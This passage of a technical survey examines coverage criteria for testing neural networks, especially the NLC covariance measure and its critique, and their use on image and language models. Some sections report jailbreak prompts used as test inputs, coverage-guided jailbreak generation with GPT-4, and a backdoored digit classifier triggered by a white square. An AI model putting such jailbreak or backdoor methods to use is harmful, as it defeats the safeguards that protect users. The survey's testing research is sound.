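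Arora and colleagues don't show that their circuits are the smallest possible, and in general nobody can expect to prove this efficiently. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that, for plain feedforward networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of at most *u* neurons is enough, on its own, to reproduce the network's answer to one input. It is also NP-complete to decide whether removing at most *u* neurons can change the answer, and to answer a similar question about patching.

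Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in a shallow network. An efficient method is unlikely to exist even for finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The problem is probably harder still if the circuit has to work for all inputs, because there may be no fast way even to check a proposed circuit.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal and is easy. Adolfi and colleagues use the term for a circuit that reproduces the answer and contains at least one known neuron whose removal changes the answer. A tester can put the neurons in any order and search for a point where removing one more changes the answer. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit. If removing all the neurons changes the answer, repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among 100,000 neurons in about 17 runs. But the circuit may still contain thousands of unnecessary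 neurons, and another order may give a different circuit.

Testing for backups is also feasible if the tester first chooses a small group. With 20 neurons, the tester can check in about a million runs whether removing each combination changes the network's answer to a given input. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far give little sign that trained networks are easier than the worst case.

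### States that no input can produce

An intervention may put the network in a state that never occurs in use. In Sun and colleagues' small network, A₁'s output is never smaller than A₃'s when the inputs are non-negative. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation a₁ − 0.5a₃, which no permitted input can make negative. At the input (0, 1), A₁ and A₃ both output 1, so the pre-activation is 0.5. Setting A₁ to zero makes it −0.5 and switches the neuron off. This correctly measures A₁'s influence, but a tester would be wrong to report the result as a possible failure.

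Patching in values from real inputs doesn't solve this problem, because values that are realistic individually can form an unrealistic combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that swapping single neurons' values between inputs will eventually produce a state outside the natural range, unless that range is a box, meaning that each neuron can take any value in its own range regardless of the others. This condition rarely holds for neurons that respond to the same image.

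Such states can also give the expected result for the wrong reason. In an example by Grant and colleagues, a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. They shifted the hidden values of class B inputs by the average difference between the classes, and the answer changed to A. In one of the two cases, it changed only because a neuron switched on that is off for all the natural inputs, so the change doesn't confirm that the shift captures how the network tells the classes apart.

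They suggest checking which ReLUs an intervention switches. A tester could do this with DeepCT's record of pair settings. In the small network, this check would flag "A₁ off and A₃ on", the unreachable setting that the intervention created. It would also flag reachable settings that the tests had missed.

To turn an effect inside the network into a failure a user could encounter, the tester still has to find an input that produces that effect. Interventions can help choose which pairs of neurons to search for, but the search remains NP-complete.

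## Measuring a whole layer by covariance: the NLC criterion

One way to avoid searching for particular pairs of neurons is to have no list of targets. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how much the neuron outputs in each layer vary across the test suite and how much they vary together. The capital L stands for "layer", which they regard as the smallest unit of computation because its neurons process features jointly.

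Three years later, at the same software engineering conference, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) published a critique, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, although they accept that it can help generate tests.

### From a covariance matrix to a score

A layer with *m* neurons has *m* variances, which measure how far each neuron's output spreads around its average, and a covariance for every pair. The covariance matrix is an *m*-by-*m* table with the variances on the diagonal and each covariance in two places. A layer's score is the average size of the entries, ignoring their signs:

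$$\text{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\text{cov}(v_i, v_j)|$$

The network's score is the sum over its layers.

In DeepCT's example with four neurons and four tests, each neuron is on in half the tests. If the outputs are 0 and 1, each variance is 0.25. Neurons n₁ and n₃ always match, as do n₂ and n₄, so the covariance of each pair is also 0.25. The other pairs have a covariance of zero. Eight of the matrix's 16 entries are therefore 0.25. They sum to 2, so the score is 2/16 = 0.125.

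### Memory and speed

The matrix for a layer of 4,096 neurons contains 16.8 million numbers, which take 67 megabytes at four bytes each. Doubling the layer's width quadruples the memory. Using a separate matrix for each layer still takes much less memory than MDSC, an earlier criterion that measures how unusual a test's neuron outputs are. MDSC needs a matrix over all the neurons for each class, which comes to about 3 terabytes for ResNet50, with 27,560 neurons and 1,000 ImageNet classes.

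NLC runs well on graphics processors (GPUs) because most of its computation, like that of exact pair coverage, is one matrix multiplication, and GPUs can perform many steps of that multiplication at once. On ResNet50, NLC took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and 431.5 seconds for counting patterns of the most active neurons. Yuan and colleagues had also rewritten the earlier criteria in matrix form, which made them over 100 times faster than the original loops.

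A tester can add a batch of *B* tests to *N* earlier ones without running the earlier ones again. If μ stands for the average outputs, the new matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{N\,\Sigma_{\text{old}} + B\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}}{N+B} + \frac{NB}{(N+B)^2}\,(\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}})(\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}})^{\top}$$

Each update changes every entry of the matrix, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the layer's width. Yuan and colleagues say it grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

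### Eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to meet eight requirements of their own. Four concern what a criterion should describe: the neurons' exact outputs, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs, and the density of that distribution, meaning where outputs cluster and where they are rare. The other four are practical. A criterion should be able to use information from the training data and run as matrix operations, and it should need little computation to update and have no settings for the tester to choose.

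By their assessment, NLC meets all eight requirements, while none of twelve earlier criteria meets them all. The last requirement matters because the choice of threshold can change neuron coverage results. On ResNet50, the CIFAR-10 test images added 0.026 percentage points to the neuron coverage of the training data at a threshold of 0.25, but 2.15 points at 0.75.

The claim about density is more doubtful. Suppose a neuron outputs −10 in half of 200 tests and 10 in the other half. Its variance is 100. If it instead outputs 0 in 198 tests, −100 in one and 100 in the other, its variance is also 100, although the densities are very different. NLC therefore doesn't describe the density, although it often changes when the density does.

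### When more tests lower the score

Software engineers normally expect a coverage score to be monotonic: adding tests never lowers it. Weyuker (1986) made this an axiom in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, reasoning that running unnecessary tests can't make a well-tested program badly tested. Criteria that count targets satisfy the axiom because a target stays covered once a test has reached it.

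NLC's formula doesn't satisfy the requirement that adding tests should never lower coverage. In an example by Kim and colleagues, two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The average is zero, so the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Two more tests give outputs of +5 and −5, and the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this problem by having the program ignore any test that doesn't raise the score. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the program ignores the other two tests and the score is 100. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and the other two tests raise it to 62.5. Running the tests one at a time in the order 10, 5, −10, −5 gives 72.2.

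To measure the effect of order, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three image classifiers on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. These are the extremes of 20 runs, so two random orders will usually differ by less. Most of the suites that Yuan and colleagues compared differ in score by far more than 10%, but the order could decide a comparison between two similar suites. Ren and colleagues also warn that NLC+, a variant they tried on language models, is sensitive to order.

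### No known maximum

In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May (1997) define a coverage measure as a number between 0 and 1, and take as an axiom that exhaustive testing scores 1. NLC has no such scale. Kim and colleagues call it unbounded and object that a tester can't tell when to stop. For an image classifier, NLC does have a maximum, because pixel values are limited and so the neurons can't output arbitrarily large values. But nobody knows what that maximum is, and even approximating a network's largest output is NP-hard.

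The maximum would also be an odd goal. If a neuron's output can lie between −10 and 10, two tests at the ends of the range give the highest possible variance, 100, while a suite spread evenly over the whole range gives 33.3.

Older criteria don't fully meet the standard either. Even exhaustive testing may score below 100% if DeepCT or SS coverage lists targets that no test can reach. Weyuker notes the same problem with program branches that no input can execute. A list of targets does at least show which ones the tests haven't reached.

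Yuan and colleagues reject the comparison with code coverage, arguing that a statement in a program either runs or doesn't, while neurons have continuous outputs and work together. They also point out that reaching 100% means little for a network. The CIFAR-10 training images alone give ResNet50 full neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, after which that criterion can't guide further tests. They therefore set no maximum for NLC and advise developers to raise it as far as they can. They suggest that when a neuron's variance stops rising, this indicates that the tests have explored nearly all of its behaviour.

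Kim and colleagues trace the disagreement to two of the eight requirements. Dividing each neuron's range into intervals would produce a finite list of targets, which would make the score monotonic and independent of order. But the score would no longer use the exact outputs, and the tester would have to choose the number of intervals. Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure based on volume might avoid this trade-off, though it could take a lot of computation.

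### What the sum conceals

Adding up the entries of the matrix also loses information about which neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues compare two matrices for a layer of three neurons:

| | Σ₁ | Σ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each neuron | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance of the first and second | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of the second and third | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of the first and third | 0 | 2 |

Each covariance appears twice in its matrix, so the entries of each matrix add up to 16, and both layers have an NLC of 16/9, or about 1.78. But the second neuron varies with both of the others in Σ₁ and with neither in Σ₂, where the first and third vary together.

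Kim and colleagues would prefer the determinant, which reflects the volume the outputs occupy. The determinant is 56 for Σ₁ and 48 for Σ₂. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and wouldn't solve the problems of monotonicity, order and bounds.

The determinant has another drawback in wide layers. It is zero if any neuron has the same output in every test, for instance because the neuron is always off. It is also zero unless there are more tests than neurons, so a layer of 4,096 neurons needs at least 4,097 tests for a nonzero determinant.

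Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) met similar difficulties in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, where they used a determinant to measure how varied a set of images is. They had to delete duplicates, keep each set smaller than the number of image features, and take logarithms because the values became too large for a computer to store. More varied sets tended to reveal more kinds of error, but the rank correlations were modest, mostly between 0.25 and 0.39.

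Adding up the layers' NLC values causes a separate problem. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total for every network and dataset they tried. Variance depends on the scale of a layer's outputs, and this scale can be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but multiplies that layer's NLC by 100. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, or putting the layers on a common scale before adding them.

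### Do higher scores go to better test suites?

Yuan and colleagues tested whether NLC gives higher scores to more diverse suites. They compared the original test images with a suite of the same size made by adding random noise to just 100 of them, and with a noisy suite ten times as large. They expected the original images to score highest and the smaller noisy suite lowest. The table shows how much each suite increased coverage over that of the training data, for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10.

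| Criterion | Original images | Large noisy suite | Small noisy suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 2.15% | 4.54% | 2.52% |
| Patterns of the ten most active neurons | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

NLC ranked the suites in the expected order for all three image classifiers on both datasets, and for a text classifier. Most other criteria gave the largest suite the highest score.

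They found a similar contrast with BigGAN, a network that generates images of a requested class. For its CIFAR-10 version, 3,200 inputs spread over all ten classes had an NLC of 654, while 16,000 inputs from only five classes had an NLC of 281. The number of inputs also mattered, since 32,000 from all ten classes scored 1,052. A random tenth of a suite should have about the same covariances as the whole, so this increase with size probably comes from the rule of updating only when the score rises, which gives a larger suite more chances to raise it.

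Kim and colleagues dispute the expected order, arguing that noisy copies that look alike to a person may be quite different to the network. They compared histograms of neuron outputs using a measure that is zero when two histograms are identical. Noisy copies of 100 random images differed from the full test set by only 0.00006, compared with 0.011 for copies of 100 similar images. This shows that the copies of random images produced much the same range of neuron values as the full test set, but not that they produced the same combinations. It still seems reasonable to call 10,000 different photographs more diverse than noisy copies of 100.

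The experiment on faults is harder to interpret. On ResNet50, adversarial examples made from training images had an NLC of 2.4 or 22.9, depending on the attack, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary test images. Yuan and colleagues suspected that some rival criteria gave adversarial examples high scores only because the images were unusual. To check this, they altered 1,000 test images with the same two attacks without changing the network's answers. They expected these images to score below the full set of 10,000, and their NLC was indeed lower, at 0.20 and 0.13. Three rival criteria failed the check in most or all cases.

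Kim and colleagues object that such images may be valuable tests, because they lie closer to the point where the network's answer changes. They made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier and counted how many each suite exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44 and the altered images 46. This difference is small. They also appear to have altered the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues based their proposed order partly on the ordinary suite being ten times larger.

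Their stronger, more general objection is that a suite of only unusual cases may find many faults and still leave ordinary behaviour untested, so a suite that finds more faults doesn't necessarily have higher coverage. They suggest comparing suites only when one contains the other, or measuring how well each criterion responds to known faults.

### Using NLC to generate tests

NLC's strongest results come from a task that doesn't need a maximum or an agreed ranking of suites. Yuan and colleagues started with 1,000 images and repeatedly altered them, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. In each of up to 10,000 rounds, the program tried up to 50 alterations and kept the first that raised the coverage score without changing the image too much. The table shows how many of the kept images ResNet50 misclassified. The random baseline kept every altered image without any checks.

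| Guidance | CIFAR-10: errors / images kept | ImageNet: errors / images kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4,730 / 10,000 | 6,448 / 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 / 1,817 | 3,309 / 4,157 |
| Patterns of most active neurons | 5,983 / 9,380 | 7,190 / 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 / 10,000 | 9,975 / 10,000 |

The images kept under NLC also had the best scores on two standard measures of how natural they look. The ImageNet errors were spread over 732 classes, compared with 595 for random alterations. Kim and colleagues call this experiment properly designed and agree that NLC can be useful for guiding automatic test generation, with the reservation that it is not monotonic.

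The same experiment also casts doubt on stopping when the score levels off. NLC was still rising in the last of the 10,000 rounds on both datasets, while neuron coverage had become hard to increase much earlier.

### What covariance leaves out

For neurons with fixed variances, NLC is highest when all of them rise and fall together, so NLC and pair coverage can rank test suites differently. The table shows NLC calculated from each complete suite for four neurons with outputs of 0 or 1.

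| Test suite | Pair settings covered | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 1111 | 12 of 24 | 0.25 |
| DeepCT's four tests | 20 of 24 | 0.125 |
| 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 24 of 24 | 0.09 |
| All 16 combinations | 24 of 24 | 0.0625 |

The suite that includes every combination has the lowest score. Real outputs aren't limited to 0 and 1, and a more varied suite may raise the variances enough to outweigh this effect, though the formula doesn't guarantee it. The original images did so in the diversity experiment.

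Covariance also misses some relationships among three neurons. In the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110, any two of the neurons determine the third, yet the covariance between each pair is zero. A suite of all eight combinations has the same covariance matrix.

A covariance between two neurons in a layer also doesn't mean that one affects the other. Both may respond to the same input, as A₁ and A₃ do in Sun and colleagues' small network. If a tester set all of A₁'s outgoing weights to zero, A₁ would no longer influence any later neuron, but the covariance matrix of its layer would stay the same. The next layer's matrix might change, but it has no entry that links that layer's neurons to A₁.

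## Do these criteria find faults? Evidence from image and language models

Experiments on coverage often mix three questions: whether test suites with higher coverage contain more inputs that the network gets wrong, whether they contain more varied inputs, and whether generating tests to raise the coverage score finds more errors. Guo and colleagues describe the assumption behind coverage-guided generation, which is that tests exploring more of a model's behaviour are more likely to reveal errors.

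A test set can contain many errors but little variety, as a thousand misclassified copies of one photograph would. A generator may also find errors because of how it alters inputs, whether or not coverage helps. Li and Ma doubted structural coverage in 2019 because they thought the faults more likely came from the search for adversarial examples than from coverage.

### Evidence from image networks

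Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, studied the effects of generating test inputs to raise neuron coverage. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that pushes the neurons in a layer towards similar levels of activation, which switches on neurons that would otherwise stay off. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks, six that classify images and two that steer a car.

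They then checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage had more successful attacks, more natural-looking images and a more even spread of answers. The table shows how many of 64 results for each property supported this link and how many showed the opposite.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
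| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

Raising neuron coverage therefore rarely helped and often did harm. But an attack with the extra term has two goals that can conflict, so the result doesn't show that suites with high coverage for other reasons contain fewer faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless. They also note that code coverage may be a poor guide to defects in ordinary software.

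Their study included only criteria for single neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* also included SS coverage and its three variants, applied to feature maps instead of neurons. It compared fourteen scores on MNIST classifiers, counting different settings of the same criterion as separate scores.

To test the effect of variety, it used the sets of 800 images, which contained between one and ten different digits. Eleven scores were highest for the set with all ten. The three exceptions were SS and SV coverage, which were 0% for every set, and neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, which was always 100%.

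To test for faults, the paper replaced up to 10% of a set of 1,000 images with adversarial examples. Ten scores rose, including SS coverage, which started at zero. Fewer scores rose for a network with a backdoor, which classified any image with a small white square in the corner as a 7. Replacing 10% of the images with ones that had the square cut accuracy from 98.5% to 89.6%, but raised only five scores. Neither SS coverage nor any of its variants was among them, and SV and VS coverage fell.

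The overview rescales the changes in each score by that score's range, so its comparison shows which scores rose but not by how much. The adversarial examples also came from the strongest of five levels of alteration. Without equally altered images that the network still classified correctly, we can't tell whether the scores changed because the network made errors or because the images were unusual.

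### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

Ren and colleagues included such a comparison in their study of transformer language models. First they had to decide what to count as a neuron. Each block of a transformer consists of attention heads and a feed-forward part, which contains the ordinary neurons. They counted four sets of values in each block:

- the outputs of the attention heads
- the result of combining those outputs
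- the values in the middle of the feed-forward part
- the final output of the feed-forward part

This definition of a neuron excludes the query, key and value vectors, which the model uses to calculate attention. For Llama 2 7B, whose layers are 4,096 and 11,008 values wide, it gives 23,296 neurons per block and about 745,000 across all 32 blocks.

Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's values over all the tokens in a text. Measuring coverage this way takes less computation but can hide short bursts of activity. A neuron that outputs 10 for one token and 0 for the other 99 has an average of 0.1, which is below every threshold they used.

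Averaging each neuron's output across tokens is a bigger problem for criteria about combinations. Suppose a text has two tokens. One neuron outputs 2 for the first token and 0 for the second, and another outputs 0 and then 2. Both average 1, so a tester would record them as active at the same time, although they were never active for the same token.

Ren and colleagues ruled out t-way, path and SS coverage and top-*k* patterns because of their cost, and the two criteria that need relevance propagation. That left four criteria for single neurons:

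- Neuron coverage.
- Multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range on the training data into intervals and measures the share that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage, which measures how often tests push neurons above or below that range.
- Strong activation coverage, which counts only values above the range.

They also ran three criteria that involve several neurons: CC on three layers, NLC calculated from the whole suite, and NLC+, which ignores any test that would lower the score. The main results are for BERT (110 million parameters), T5 (220 million) and Llama 2 (7 billion).

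### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They altered each text in two ways, making an adversarial version that changed the model's answer and a noisy version that didn't. In one question pair, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused the model to wrongly classify the two questions as equivalent. They then added either the adversarial texts or the noisy ones to the originals and compared the scores. The table shows the changes for decoder models, the family that includes Llama 2.

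| Criterion | Noisy texts added | Adversarial texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | +0.019 | +0.041 |
| Multisection coverage, 100 intervals | +0.038 | +0.042 |
| Boundary coverage | +0.216 | +0.221 |
| Strong activation coverage | +0.218 | +0.226 |
| NLC | −0.019 | −0.013 |
| NLC+ | +0.025 | +0.018 |
| CC | +0.001 | +0.006 |

Ren and colleagues report that, across all models and settings, adversarial texts had an average advantage over noisy ones of 0.32 percentage points, but their results section gives 0.28 and adding up their table gives 0.23. Whichever figure is right, harmless noise produced about 95% of the increase in coverage. Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new, and whether the model got them wrong made little difference.

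Some results differed from the average. On decoder models, CC rose six times as much for adversarial texts as for noisy ones, but the gap was only half a percentage point. CC was also the only multi-neuron criterion with a statistically significant difference on all three types of transformer, though some single-neuron criteria had one too. These gaps may not be due to errors, because an attack keeps changing a text until the model's answer changes, and adversarial texts may therefore contain more changes than noisy ones.

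NLC fell because most of the added texts closely resembled the originals. A new test lowers a neuron's variance whenever the neuron's output is within about one standard deviation of its average. NLC+ avoids such falls, but adversarial texts didn't raise the score significantly more than noise did on any type of transformer.

### Jailbreaks compared with ordinary prompts

A language model may also fail by answering a request it should refuse. Prompts designed to cause this are called jailbreaks. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, tested five criteria with jailbreaks on four models, from OPT with 125 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 27 billion. They left out CC because it took hundreds of times as long as neuron coverage.

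The experiment started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of them or 500 jailbreaks. Coverage under a good criterion should rise little for paraphrases and more for jailbreaks. The table shows the average increases in the attention layers, measured at the last token of each prompt. TensorFuzz coverage groups similar outputs of a whole layer and counts the groups.

| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Jailbreaks added |
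|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Neurons ever among the ten most active | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Patterns of the most active neuron | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz coverage | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% |

Patterns of the most active neuron did not distinguish jailbreaks from paraphrases here, because almost every prompt produced a new pattern. Adding 500 paraphrases to the 1,500 original prompts increased the number of patterns by about a third, the maximum possible, and so did adding 500 jailbreaks. The patterns worked better in Llama 2's feed-forward layers, where the original prompts produced only 533. Paraphrases increased that number by 21% and jailbreaks by 91%. In Gemma 2's feed-forward layers, the two increases were again almost equal.

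The average for NLC also combines very different results across models. Jailbreaks raised NLC by 109% in OPT's attention layers but only 5% in Llama 2's. Zhou and colleagues prefer neuron coverage and the count of neurons among the ten most active because both gave more consistent results across models.

Many jailbreaks use unusual templates and instructions, so they differ from ordinary questions in wording as well as effect. The scores also rose for OPT and Pythia, which had no safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the templates may be part of the reason. Harmless requests written in the same templates would have been a useful comparison.

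Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, reversed the starting point by using harmful requests as the original suite. They also introduced criteria based on directions instead of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the values in a layer, so each prompt has one number for each direction. They chose the 64 directions along which a model's internal states varied most across 100 harmful prompts.

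One of these criteria, pairwise concept coverage, is close to DeepCT. The 64 directions form 2,016 pairs, and a suite covers a pair if the numbers for both directions exceed a threshold on the same prompt. DeepCT would also require the other three combinations of above and below the threshold. The table shows the average increases for three 7-billion-parameter models on one collection of harmful requests. Each row represents the addition of the same number of prompts to the original suite.

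| Prompts added | Single directions | Pairs of directions | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Reworded copies | 0.6% | 0.7% | −1.0% |
| Harmless requests | 0% | 0.4% | 8.5% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 5.0% | 6.9% | 1.2% |

Pair coverage rose little for copies and harmless requests, as Wei and colleagues wanted. But the score for single directions also rose little, so these results give little reason to think the pairs matter. Successful jailbreaks raised pair coverage only slightly more than other harmful requests did, and on Vicuna, one of the three models, they raised it less. On Qwen 2.5, another of the three, the original suite had already covered almost every pair.

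The study's design also partly explains the low scores for harmless requests. Wei and colleagues found the directions from harmful prompts alone, so harmless prompts were less likely to move far along them. The directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, and those differences may have as much to do with the prompts' subject as with safety.

Both groups measured NLC on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. When the suite started with ordinary questions, jailbreaks raised NLC by 5% in the attention layers. When it started with harmful requests, jailbreaks raised NLC by only 2%, while harmless requests raised it by 9%. NLC therefore rises most for prompts unlike those already in the suite, whether or not they make the model fail. This fits what Ren and colleagues found with noise.

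### Coverage and variety

If the scores respond to new kinds of input, they should be better at measuring variety, and Ren and colleagues found that they are. In one test, they compared 5,000 different texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a small subset, one the same size as the original and the other larger. They expected the original texts to score highest and the smaller suite of copies lowest.

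The scores matched this order in 26 of 33 cases, where each case is one setting of a criterion on one model. Random orderings would match in about one case in six. Boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and CC matched the order on all three models, but NLC matched it on only one and NLC+ on two. With translation and summarisation tasks included, the scores matched in 44 of 55 cases (the paper gives the total as 56, but its tables contain 55).

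The other test concerned the balance of classes in a suite. Ren and colleagues compared suites of 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. They expected the scores to rise in that order, and they did in 30 of 33 cases. For criteria that count targets, adding texts to a suite can't lower the score, so the comparison between the two suites of 5,000 is more useful.

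NLC did well on the language models. Replacing half the texts with texts from another class raised it by 64% to 72%, depending on the model. CC more than quadrupled on Llama 2, from 0.004 to 0.017. Two of the three failures involved neuron coverage on BERT, where coverage was already close to 100%, and the third involved NLC+.

A tester with labelled texts can count how many belong to each class. Coverage would be more useful when the texts are unlabelled, and Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts people should label. The result doesn't favour combinations of neurons, because boundary and strong activation coverage, like CC, passed all of these tests, and they measure one neuron at a time.

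### Steering a test generator

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage can guide a search. They started with 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. The guided versions of the search returned a text to the queue for further changes if it raised coverage. The table shows how many of the new texts changed a classifier's answer.

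| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from coverage guidance is 4.56% in the abstract but 3.35% in the introduction. The results match the abstract, since the share of adversarial texts rose from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. That is 29% more adversarial texts, so the paper understates the improvement by calling it slight. But this result is for three criteria together, and neuron coverage alone added only 15 texts, which could easily be chance.

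The comparison also holds the number of texts fixed but does not account for computing time. Using all three criteria took about four and a half minutes longer for classification and over two hours longer for translation and summarisation. Random search could have used that time to try more texts.

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote five jailbreaks aimed at Llama 2. They continued either from the versions that raised coverage most or from random ones. In the fifth round, the coverage-guided search had 32 successful jailbreaks and the random search had 12. The exact difference deserves little weight because the experiment used only five starting prompts.

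*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes nine criteria for language models, based on attention heads, single neurons and the model's uncertainty. One counts a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold at any point while the model writes its answer. On a set of factual questions, Llama 2 7B answered untruthfully in 86% of the tests guided by this criterion, compared with 60% when the testing program kept altered questions at random. The alterations included deleting random words, so some of the untruthful answers may be reasonable responses to damaged questions.

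These results are more encouraging than those of Harel-Canada and colleagues, probably because the programs for language models use coverage only to decide which altered inputs to develop further. Harel-Canada and colleagues made higher coverage part of the attack's goal, where it could interfere with finding errors. NLC worked well for choosing inputs to develop when testing image classifiers, but none of the three studies used it, or any other record of how neurons vary together, to guide the search on a language model.

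### How fair are these tests?

Defenders of coverage can reply that adversarial examples are only one kind of fault, but the evidence also includes backdoors, jailbreaks, and toxic or untruthful answers. The experiments that included untruthful answers, however, used criteria for single neurons, attention heads or uncertainty, so a criterion based on combinations might still help find factual mistakes. Ren and colleagues list prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, as another type of failure to test.

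Kim and colleagues' objection to the experiments on NLC also applies here. A suite made up only of edge cases may find many faults and still deserve a low score. This objection weakens studies that only correlate coverage with the number of errors. It is a weaker reply to Ren and colleagues' comparison with noise, because both of their enlarged suites contained the same 5,000 ordinary texts. The suites differed only in whether the added texts caused errors, and that hardly affected the score. Measuring how criteria respond to known faults, as Kim and colleagues suggest, would be a fairer test for language models too.

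*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the more basic problem that high coverage may only mean the test set shares the training set's biases. This is because neurons represent features the network learned from its training data. For example, if a network learned to drive only from daytime photographs and has no neurons that respond to features of night-time roads, daytime tests alone could reach full coverage. Testing combinations of neurons doesn't solve this, because those neurons still represent only features the network has learned.

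One way to avoid this problem is to base the targets on what people want the system to do. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) takes its targets from the requirements in a prompt. It measures how surprising a test is to a language model given the whole prompt, then again with the model's attention focused on one requirement. If the surprise falls by enough, the test counts as covering that requirement. The targets therefore don't depend on which features the model has learned, but the score still depends on the model's ability to connect a test with the right requirement.

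### Combinations that remain untested

Researchers have tested few of the multi-neuron criteria on large language models. The table lists the largest model with published results for each criterion.

| Criterion | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|
| NLC | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters |
| Patterns of the most active neuron | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters |
| TensorFuzz coverage | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters |
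| CC | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, three layers only |
| DeepCT's t-way criteria | None |
| SS, SV, VS and VV coverage | None |
| Sekhon and Fleming's triples | None |
| DeepPath's path coverage | None |
| DeepCon's contribution coverage | None |
| Importance-driven coverage and NPC | None |

Even 27 billion parameters is modest, since Wei and colleagues note that modern language models reach hundreds of billions.

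The computation required is a weak reason not to measure coverage of pairs of neurons within a layer. The widest layer in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, which form 60.6 million pairs. If a tester averages over tokens, as Ren and colleagues did, measuring pair coverage for 5,000 texts in all 32 blocks takes about 27 trillion multiplications. Running the model on those texts takes about 1.4 quadrillion if they average 40 tokens each, so measuring pair coverage would add about 2% to the computation.

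SS coverage is harder to transfer. Sekhon and Fleming pointed out in 2019 that Sun and colleagues' criteria assume a fully connected feedforward network and don't carry over to networks with attention. In a transformer, each part of a block adds its result to its input, so values from earlier blocks can bypass a layer and reach the next one. Attention also brings in values from other tokens. Even if a tester held every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer fixed, these other values could still change the decision neuron.
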